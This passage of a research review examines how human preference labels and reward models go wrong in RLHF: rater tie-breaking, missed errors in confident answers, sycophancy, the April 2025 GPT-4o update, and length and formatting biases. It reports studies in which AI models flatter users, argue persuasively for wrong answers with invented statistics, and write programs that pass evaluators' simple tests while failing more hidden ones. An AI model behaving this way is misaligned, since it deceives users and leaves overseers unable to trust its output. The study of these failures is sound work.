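Picking one winner per prompt distorted the results. Response A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B received slightly more approvals than A in total. If all three had been equally acceptable and every tie had gone to the earlier letter, the expected numbers of wins would have been about 56, 31 and 19. Much of A's lead could therefore come from tie-breaking. A reward model can avoid this problem by giving several responses similar scores. But if raters must always choose between two equally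 good responses, their labels will depend on whatever small differences they happen to notice.

Discarding items that raters disagree on can also skew a dataset. In *DisaBench*, an additional rater settled the 143 responses on which the original two had disagreed, and judged 57 of them harmful. About 67 of the 382 undisputed responses were harmful. A developer who kept only the undisputed responses would have lost nearly half of the harmful ones and estimated the harm rate at 17.5% instead of 23.6%.

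### Do raters judge common situations better?

Dense data would deserve more trust if raters agreed more, or judged better, in common situations. No published study appears to have tested this directly by sorting preference pairs by frequency and comparing the labels with one another or with reference labels. Datasets often come with a single agreement coefficient for all items, and Artstein warns in a chapter on annotator agreement that such figures can hide differences between kinds of item.

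Indirect evidence shows no clear tendency for raters to agree more in categories with more pairs. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was 0.896 for the 18,638 general pairs and 0.894 for the 4,918 pairs on science and mathematics, but different people rated the two groups, and the filtering may have removed any difference. In the street photographs that *UrbanAlign* uses, the two questions with the most pairs, about safety and liveliness, had the lowest agreement, at 82% and 78%. Agreement on the other four was between 83% and 87%. The categories also differ in subject, which may affect agreement more than the number of pairs does.

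People can also be inconsistent when they rate routine exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, where the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. Eighteen of these were greetings, thanks and similar stock phrases. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These counts don't give an error rate, because the sample contains only contradictions and because short greetings are more likely to recur word for word. A rater also has little to get right or wrong in such an exchange.

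Practice could still improve judgement on common tasks. Someone who has compared hundreds of answers about resetting a router may learn the correct steps and notice when one is missing. Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposing traditions in the study of expert judgement, agreed that experience has this effect only when the environment contains regular, valid cues and people have enough opportunity to learn them. Experienced firefighters can often sense that a building is about to collapse, because there are early signs and they have seen many fires. Political forecasters, even experienced ones, predict distant events no better than newspaper readers do, because the events are too irregular. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate.

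Raters get such feedback on some tasks. A programmer who runs two pieces of code soon learns which one works, and a user who follows the router instructions soon learns whether they work. Wang, Zeng and colleagues encouraged their raters to check claims online, which can give feedback on facts. But a paid rater who approves a plausible answer about tax or medicine usually never hears what happened to someone who followed it.

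Through quality control, raters often learn whether they agree with others rather than whether they are right. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI chose its labellers partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. Selecting for agreement helps if the researchers are right, and reviewers who check facts can pass on what they find. But if raters are compared only with other people's opinions, practice may teach them to predict their colleagues' labels. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, labels improved the reward model most when annotators had to look up facts and run code. This is better evidence that checking answers helps than that repeated exposure does.

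Misleading feedback can make experience harmful. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could tell which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Experience had made him confident, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

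They also observe that professional skill is usually uneven. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud, because the two tasks provide different cues. A rater who compares code every day could likewise become expert at judging whether it runs but not whether it is secure.

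## In which common situations do raters make the same mistake?

In studies that checked raters against an independent standard, the evidence is strongest for two shared mistakes. Most people overlook factual errors in confidently written responses, and most approve persuasive wrong answers when they lack the time to check them. Raters' preference for responses that agree with the user is better known, but it is weaker, and much of it is not a mistake.

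Dense data can mislead a reward model only if most raters, in a common kind of comparison, prefer the response that is worse by the standard they were meant to apply. Many biases are too weak to cause this, because most raters still choose correctly.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some responses authoritative and persuasive, others cautious and uncertain, and others simpler or more complex. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each of the 1,500 responses contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

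| Style of response | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude refusals. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven of the errors in assertive responses, compared with just over half in cautious ones. Complex language had much less effect on how many errors they reported.

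The researchers' rates are based on at most about 60 responses per style, so it is uncertain whether assertive responses contained more errors than cautious ones. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. The low rates probably describe errors that majorities missed, rather than the carelessness of a few individuals, because in an earlier experiment with a similar setup, four people judged each response and the most common verdict counted.

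Lack of time is a likely reason why raters missed errors in confident responses. Crowdworkers received £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for a list of possible errors. They may have relied on a confident tone instead of checking.

Other results also suggest that general impressions affected judgements of fact. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed people a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. People marked these responses as containing more factual errors, even though being off topic does not make a statement false and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

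Raters who overlook an error may still prefer the better response. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the responses seemed. In the earlier experiment, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal did. An assertive tone could therefore raise a response's score while its mistakes lower it only a little. But Hosking and colleagues did not measure how often people prefer an assertive wrong answer to a cautious right one.

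The situation is common, since most pairs of responses differ at least a little in how confident they sound. About one in five ordinary responses also contained factual errors, although these responses came from 2023 models, and current models probably make fewer mistakes on such tasks.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 qualities, including truthfulness, empathy, authority and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these comparisons. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward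 model trained on the same dataset.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether a response was preferred, although authority was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred. No single quality changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

A bias of that size changes which response wins only when the choice is close. In a logistic model, a truthful response that would otherwise win 55% of votes drops to 49% if the other response gains the full six-point advantage by matching the user's beliefs. A truthful response that would otherwise win 70% still wins 65%.

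The regression also cannot show whether raters were wrong to prefer agreement, because the user may have been right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claims were valid. The model also graded how strongly each response challenged or validated the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flagged responses that agreed with claims needing correction or qualification. They applied this method to conversations that contained at least one claim, drawn from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

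| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Preferred response was less agreeable | Raters' choice of the inappropriate response when only one was flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 50% |

In the remaining pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. The last column is calculated from the published rates. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response was flagged in 10.9% of pairs and only the other one in 8.8%, so voters chose the flagged response in about 55% of the pairs where just one was flagged.

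Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, preferred responses were more agreeable than rejected ones by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When only one response wrongly challenged the user, Chatbot Arena voters chose it just 26% of the time.

Inappropriate agreement is more worrying, because raters in two datasets chose the flagged response slightly more than half the time. Each of those datasets had at least about 2,500 pairs with a flagged response, too many for the result to be chance. Such pairs are also fairly common, making up at least about 5% of all the pairs sampled from each dataset.

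These figures don't prove that agreement caused the wrong choices. The response that agreed inappropriately may also have been longer, clearer or more useful in other ways. The main datasets have only one label per pair, so a rate of 55% could mean that a slight majority of raters would err on every pair, or that nearly all would err on some pairs and few on others.

The independent standard is imperfect too. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. But when two other language models regraded the preference data, the graders agreed only moderately about which responses were inappropriate (kappas of 0.39 to 0.52). Random grading mistakes would move the rates in the last column towards 50% and could hide part of a real effect. A bias in the grader could move them in either direction.

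The effect depends heavily on the situation. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a poor justification for how they had treated someone, the preferred responses in Chatbot Arena were more agreeable by 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment the preferred responses were less agreeable by 2.3 points. Even Chatbot Arena voters slightly favoured the less agreeable response to an invalid claim when the user seemed open to disagreement.

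Different kinds of people gave the labels, which may explain some of this. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

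They also point out that a reward model could mistakenly learn to reward agreement in general, even from correct labels. If most users' claims are valid, raters are right to prefer responses that agree with them.

When language models supply the labels, a written rubric can give every judgement the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had a language model write rubrics for them. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided correcting users who were factually wrong. After 1,000 training steps, small language models trained with rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models whose rubrics emphasised the opposite. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

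### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so there was a huge amount of feedback on its responses.

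OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the role of user feedback more precisely. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data, changes to memory and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably made the problem worse.

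This explanation includes thumbs-up data as a contributing cause but does not show that it was the main one. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and neither post reports results from training the same model without the new signal. The posts also don't report how often users gave a thumbs-up to responses that were bad by the standards of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which discourage sycophancy.

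The failure of OpenAI's checks is better documented. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model, and their ratings and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Raters may choose a false answer because they find the argument for it convincing, even if it doesn't flatter them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white. For each one, they had a language model write 4,096 deceptive arguments in its favour and used a reward model to select the highest-scoring one. They also had the language model write a response explaining why the belief was wrong.

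Five crowdworkers compared each pair of responses, one truthful and one deceptive, without looking anything up. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that the language model Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. On the hardest group, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the deceptive response higher 45% of the time.

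Raters did fairly well here, considering that the false responses were designed to fool them. Some of their apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, since the researchers acknowledge that a few of the claims could be true. The hardest group includes debatable claims, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found much worse results without asking a model to deceive anyone. The study tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

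The reference labels came from people who had no time limit. For the passages, three to five people determined the correct answer together. For the programs, the reference was a set of tests, 34 per problem on average. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. They included 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who knew Python.

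For the passages, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had usually written two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

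| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The comparison uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all questions, approval rose by 6 to 14 points while the share of correct answers barely changed. Most evaluators became less accurate, including nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

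On the passages, RLHF raised the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers from below one half to above it. If the mistakes were spread fairly evenly across questions, a majority vote of evaluators would have rejected most of the wrong answers before training and approved most of them afterwards.

The trained models had become better at arguing for false answers. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained models' evidence more convincing. In one case, a model supported its wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained models' programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even when they failed more of the full test set than the original model's programs.

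As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. These models gave more correct answers and misled people much less when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The short time limits probably made the results worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or under 4,000 words, which most people could not read in three minutes. The wrong option was also the one that had tempted the most people in an earlier study. These are hard cases, so the rates do not apply to chatbot responses in general. But many preference labels come from people with less time and less incentive to be right. Wen and colleagues note that anonymous users often spend only about a minute on a comparison.

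Cases where raters make the same mistake could also become more common as training continues. If developers collect new comparisons of the trained model's responses, they will get more labels on the kind of wrong answer that raters tend to approve. The data would then become denser where the labels are less reliable.

### Working conditions

Most documented causes of shared error are features of the responses, but the raters' circumstances might matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could change what raters prefer. Someone who spends weeks reading distressing material might start to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Raters who work for the same contractor, on similar schedules and material, could shift in the same direction.

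Let $f$ be the share of labels that people give in such a state, and $\delta$ the change in their probability of preferring one response. The overall preference probability then moves from $p_0$ to

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If 20% of labels come from stressed raters whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points, the overall shift is three points. That would reverse the majority's choice only if raters were already almost evenly split.

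Correlation between the raters' states reduces how much independent information the labels contain, but it does not change the size of this shift. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, labels from 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would be about as informative as labels from 48 independent raters.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the hypothesis is untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people who compare chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will favor validating responses more as they see more distressing material, and that the effect will be strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness. Testing the first prediction would require companies' private records of who labelled what and when.

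### Is a preference for style a mistake?

Some of these supposed errors might be matters of taste. People may like a confident tone, a warm manner or a chatbot that takes their side. What people like would then be the standard, as with the goldfish poems, and the labels would be correct. The same argument applies to the length, formatting and jargon biases that researchers have measured in trained models.

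The objection is right in many cases. A grieving person makes no error in preferring a kind response to a blunt one with the same content, and neither does a user who prefers a response that agrees with a valid claim. Instructions can also allow raters to judge by their own taste. Hosking and colleagues told the people who rated overall quality to use whatever criteria they thought important, so they were free to reward assertiveness.

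But taste does not explain mistakes about facts. Some crowdworkers were asked to look for factual errors rather than rate quality, and they still missed most of the errors in assertive responses. Wen and colleagues paid people twice as much for a correct verdict on a passage question as for an incorrect one, so they had good reason to look for the right answer rather than an appealing one.

A preference can also depend on a false belief. A rater who prefers an assertive response because it seems accurate would probably change their mind after learning that it was wrong, but a rater who likes the tone for its own sake might not. An ordinary preference label does not distinguish the two, but developers could do so by showing raters a fact-check and asking them to choose again.

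It is harder to say whether users made a mistake in the case of the GPT-4o update. They may have liked its responses at the time, even if they would have wanted something else on reflection. By planning to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, OpenAI treats the later preference as the better guide. Even if immediate enjoyment were the right standard, a developer would be wrong to take the ratings as evidence of accuracy, because users can enjoy inaccurate responses.

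### Which mistakes are frequent, shared and wrong?

The two mistakes that come closest to meeting the strict test are missing errors in confident responses and approving persuasive wrong answers. In both cases, an independent check showed that people misjudged most wrong responses, at least when the responses were assertive or the questions were about a passage. Summaries, how-to questions and questions about long documents are also common uses of chatbots. But people were judging whether each response was correct, not choosing the better of two, and a rater who misses an error may still choose the better response for another reason.

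In the misconception experiment, people chose between true and false responses and usually chose correctly, possibly because the true response explained what was wrong with the false one. Raters are probably more likely to make the same mistake when both responses look plausible and neither explains what is wrong with the other, as when two confidently worded summaries give different figures.

Raters may commonly share the mistake of favoring agreement with the user, but only in particular situations. The most plausible is when users make invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, though the standard for a mistake there is a language model's opinion about moral questions. The negative reactions to correct refusals that Peng and colleagues found are more clearly mistakes, but they were rare in the data. In the GPT-4o episode, feedback was abundant and the result was bad, but OpenAI published no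 measure of how often the feedback was wrong.

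## Does the reward model copy rater bias, amplify it or add its own?

A reward model can do all three. It learns raters' shared mistakes along with their good judgements, it can turn a slight preference in the labels into a rule it applies almost every time, and it keeps some biases of the language model it was built from. Most of the biases researchers have measured concern length, formatting and other features that vary in almost every comparison, so they occur where data is plentiful.

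### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models on pairs of responses that differ mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consists of these two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice was taken as the human preference. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public collection of about 77,000 pairs from several sources.

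On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The majority chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. The majority chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time and the models 47.5%, so the models showed almost no preference on a feature that most people disliked. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models.

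Some of the 39.4% is noise in the human verdicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%. The rate was 72% for length and 74% for flattery, and three people voting at random would average 75%, though the comparison is rough because raters could also call a tie. But noise does not explain why the models chose long and technical versions so much more often than people did. Random votes would have moved the human figures towards 50%, and so closer to the models' figures.

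The conflict between raters and models is clearest for vagueness. The raters' agreement rate was 86%, and the models ranked more than half the pairs the opposite way. The researchers rated these pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language technology.

The models and people disagreed least about list formatting, on about 13% to 15% of pairs. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Two judges who each picked lists at that rate, but otherwise chose independently, would disagree on 19% of pairs. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a shared preference for lists. The study had no reference labels to show whether the list was the better response to each question. If the preference is sometimes a mistake, the reward models have copied that mistake, and a test of agreement with raters would count it as accuracy.

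### From a mild tilt to a strong rule

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response was a list, it was labelled the better response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled better 54.4% of the time.

Even if a reward model copied these biases exactly, a system that uses its scores could still amplify them. If two responses differ only in formatting and the model has learned the raters' 65.5% preference for lists perfectly, it scores the list $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ points higher. That gap matches the raters' probabilities, but a system that always picks the higher-scoring response will pick the list every time. With jargon, the gap would be only 0.18 points, but the outcome would be the same.

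A model can also reward a visible feature in place of a quality it can't detect. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and the accurate response happens to be longer in 60% of pairs. A model that recognises accuracy gains nothing from using length, but one that doesn't will learn to favour the longer response, since that is right 60% of the time. It will then be wrong on every pair where the shorter response is accurate, even though the raters made no mistakes. More pairs of the same kind help only if they also teach the model to recognise accuracy.

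This could explain the jargon result. Technical responses may have won slightly more often in the training data because they were better informed. In the rewritten pairs, the information was roughly the same and people preferred plain wording. Different people also judged the two sets of pairs, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of raters.

The evidence that reward models rely on length is older and stronger. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions. It matched only 61.5% of held-out labels, but its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When they balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation fell to −0.13 and accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Balancing probably also left fewer pairs to learn from, so length may not account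 for the whole drop in accuracy. On a dataset of technical questions, balancing removed the correlation and lowered accuracy by eight points. On a third dataset, with synthetic labels, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the Skywork collection and tested its correctness on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting.

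| Styles of the two responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct response more elaborate | 87.6% |
| Same style | 70.6% |
| Incorrect response more elaborate | 42.4% |

When style and correctness conflicted, the reward model did worse than guessing. The bias toward style in the data is much weaker. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response wins only 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets.

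A reward model can learn to favor a format from about 100 training pairs. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every example with lists or bold text from a dataset of roughly 70,000 pairs. They then added pairs in which a response with the formatting beat the same response without it. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the response with a list in 51% of 200 test pairs. It chose the list 71.5% of the time when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs), and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%. Adding 0.7% of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

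The added labels were strongly biased, since the formatted response won every time. But the experiment shows how quickly a reward model can learn an easily detected feature when the rest of the data never contradicts it.

### What reward models memorise

Training data always includes pairs that break the simple rules, such as those in which the rater chose the shorter response. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how reward models handle such pairs. They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment, both of which record chatbot users' own preferences. For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model 25 times, leaving out about a fifth of the users each time, so each pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and left out of the other five.

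They measured how much a model memorises a pair by comparing the average probability that it gives to the rater's choice in the two cases:

$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{trained on}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{held out}\big]$$

If the model gives the rater's choice a 90% chance after training on the pair and 60% otherwise, memorisation is 0.3.

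The reward models predicted the rater's choice well on unseen pairs when the rater had chosen the longer or more complex response, or one that complied with the request. They had to memorise pairs in which the rater had chosen the simpler response or a refusal. Memorising an exception apparently does little to improve predictions on similar pairs, where the model still applies its general rule. A reward model can therefore fit the training pairs in a dense region closely and still misjudge new pairs there.

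The reward models also learned incidental patterns from how researchers had assembled the data. Twenty-one language models wrote the responses in PRISM, and the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance was which of them had written each response. The reward model favoured the styles of popular language models and did badly on unseen pairs in which the rater preferred a response from a usually unpopular one. In Community Alignment, the reward model did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English proficiency or choice of topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

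Memorisation was highest on pairs where raters had strong preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, since these pairs should be easy and the close ones are more worth memorising. In PRISM, part of the effect is by design, because the training objective required wider score gaps on pairs with strong preferences. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the objective had no such requirement.

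An ordinary reward model would probably memorise less than those Verhoeven and colleagues trained, because they made three passes over the data even though held-out accuracy was best after one. Accuracy then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Their main model had only 1 billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs with 3 billion gave similar results. The findings about style and recruitment also come from statistical associations rather than experiments on each feature.

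### Biases that remain in strong reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for biases. Three came from Liu and colleagues' project, which curated 26 million pairs, one came from the research institute AllenAI, and one was an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so they measured correctness rather than agreement with raters.

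To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The OpenAssistant model chose the correct answer over a wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded, but several newer models chose it less often. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues in its subtitle that correcting one bias at a time redirects optimisation pressure.

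Expressions of doubt also lowered scores. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge. The models could have learned this from raters who overlook errors in confident responses, but the experiment does not show where the bias came from.

The position of the correct option in a response's list of options changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model and test. Raters have no obvious reason to prefer one position in such a list, so reward models may be adding this error themselves.

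To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an answer. They included only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
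| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Even the best model stopped choosing the correct answer in almost a quarter of cases when the user suggested a wrong one. The OpenAssistant model also failed to choose the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it, so its judgements seem generally unstable. The three Skywork models shared a training pipeline but differed by up to 19 points, which suggests that the size and type of the underlying language model matter as well as the preference data.

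Fein and colleagues reduced length, hedging and position biases by removing one or a few directions from the model's internal features. The same method did not work for sycophancy. It also reduced agreement with correct suggestions, or had other drawbacks, because agreement with the user overlaps with signals the model needs.

All five reward models' scores also depended slightly on how typical a response's wording was of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This fits the sensitivity to authorship that Verhoeven and colleagues found in PRISM.

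### How training on the scores amplifies a bias

A small bias in the scores can have a large effect once developers train a language model to maximise them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived when this happens for responses that endorse a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. If a share $p$ of the original model's responses agree with the user, training changes that share by

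$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among the agreeing and the correcting responses, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. With light training, this condition reduces to agreeing responses scoring higher on average. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a language model that almost always corrects the user will change little.

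Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the agreeing response in every such pair. The reward model then scores that response 0.2 points higher. If 30% of the original model's responses agreed with the user, the share rises to 34% at $\beta = 1$, 54% at $\beta = 5$ and 76% at $\beta = 10$. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction instead, the share at $\beta = 10$ would be about 5%, so a small difference among raters can produce very different language models.

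Shapira and colleagues also linked the score gap to the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one, rather than to how often a majority prefers agreement. If 55% of raters favour agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but 90% favour the correction in the tenth, the average is slightly negative. Light training would then reduce sycophancy, even though most raters favour agreement in most pairs. The derivation assumes unlimited preference data, so collecting more of the same labels would not remove the bias.

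In the experiments, the user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question. A language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. On those questions, best-of-N sampling produced more sycophancy as N increased, and on the others it produced less.

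These results support the account of how optimisation amplifies a tilt in the scores. They don't show that raters caused the tilt, because the experiments included no rater labels for these questions.

### Leanings inherited from the base model

Some biases may come from the underlying language model's earlier training on text rather than from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It compared how the models ranked possible one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as one asking for the greatest thing ever.

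The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. Earlier work had found this contrast in two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based one scored variations of "freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based one scored variations of "love" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to such words before preference training.

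They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With the 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. With 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap narrowed as the number of pairs increased, but it took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

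Another group's reward models, trained on more than 630,000 pairs, also still showed a striking gap. The group's training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved that model's leanings too.

These leanings aren't errors in themselves, since there is no correct answer to what the greatest thing is. One-word answers about values are probably rare in preference data, which consists mostly of longer responses, so the data may have been plentiful overall but sparse for this kind of question. If so, the result partly fits the density assumption, which predicts that the starting point has the most influence on questions the comparisons hardly cover.

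A base model's biases could also affect how the reward model scores common features. After Zhang and colleagues removed all examples of bold text from the preference data, the reward model chose bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs. This is weak evidence, because the result is only about two standard errors above 50%.

### Labels, shortcuts and starting point

Where training data is dense, a reward model's errors can come from the labels, from shortcuts it learns or from its starting point, and adding data affects each differently. Correcting mistakes that most raters share requires better labels, because more labels with the same mistakes would only reinforce them.

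A reward model can learn shortcuts even when every label is right. More data helps if it contains enough pairs in which the shortcut leads to the wrong response, or if it teaches the model to recognise the quality that the shortcut stands in for. In the *WorldPM* experiments, reliance on length declined with more data, but more data may not reduce bias steadily. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work on other machine-learning models in which the degree to which they amplified bias did not consistently rise or fall with dataset size.

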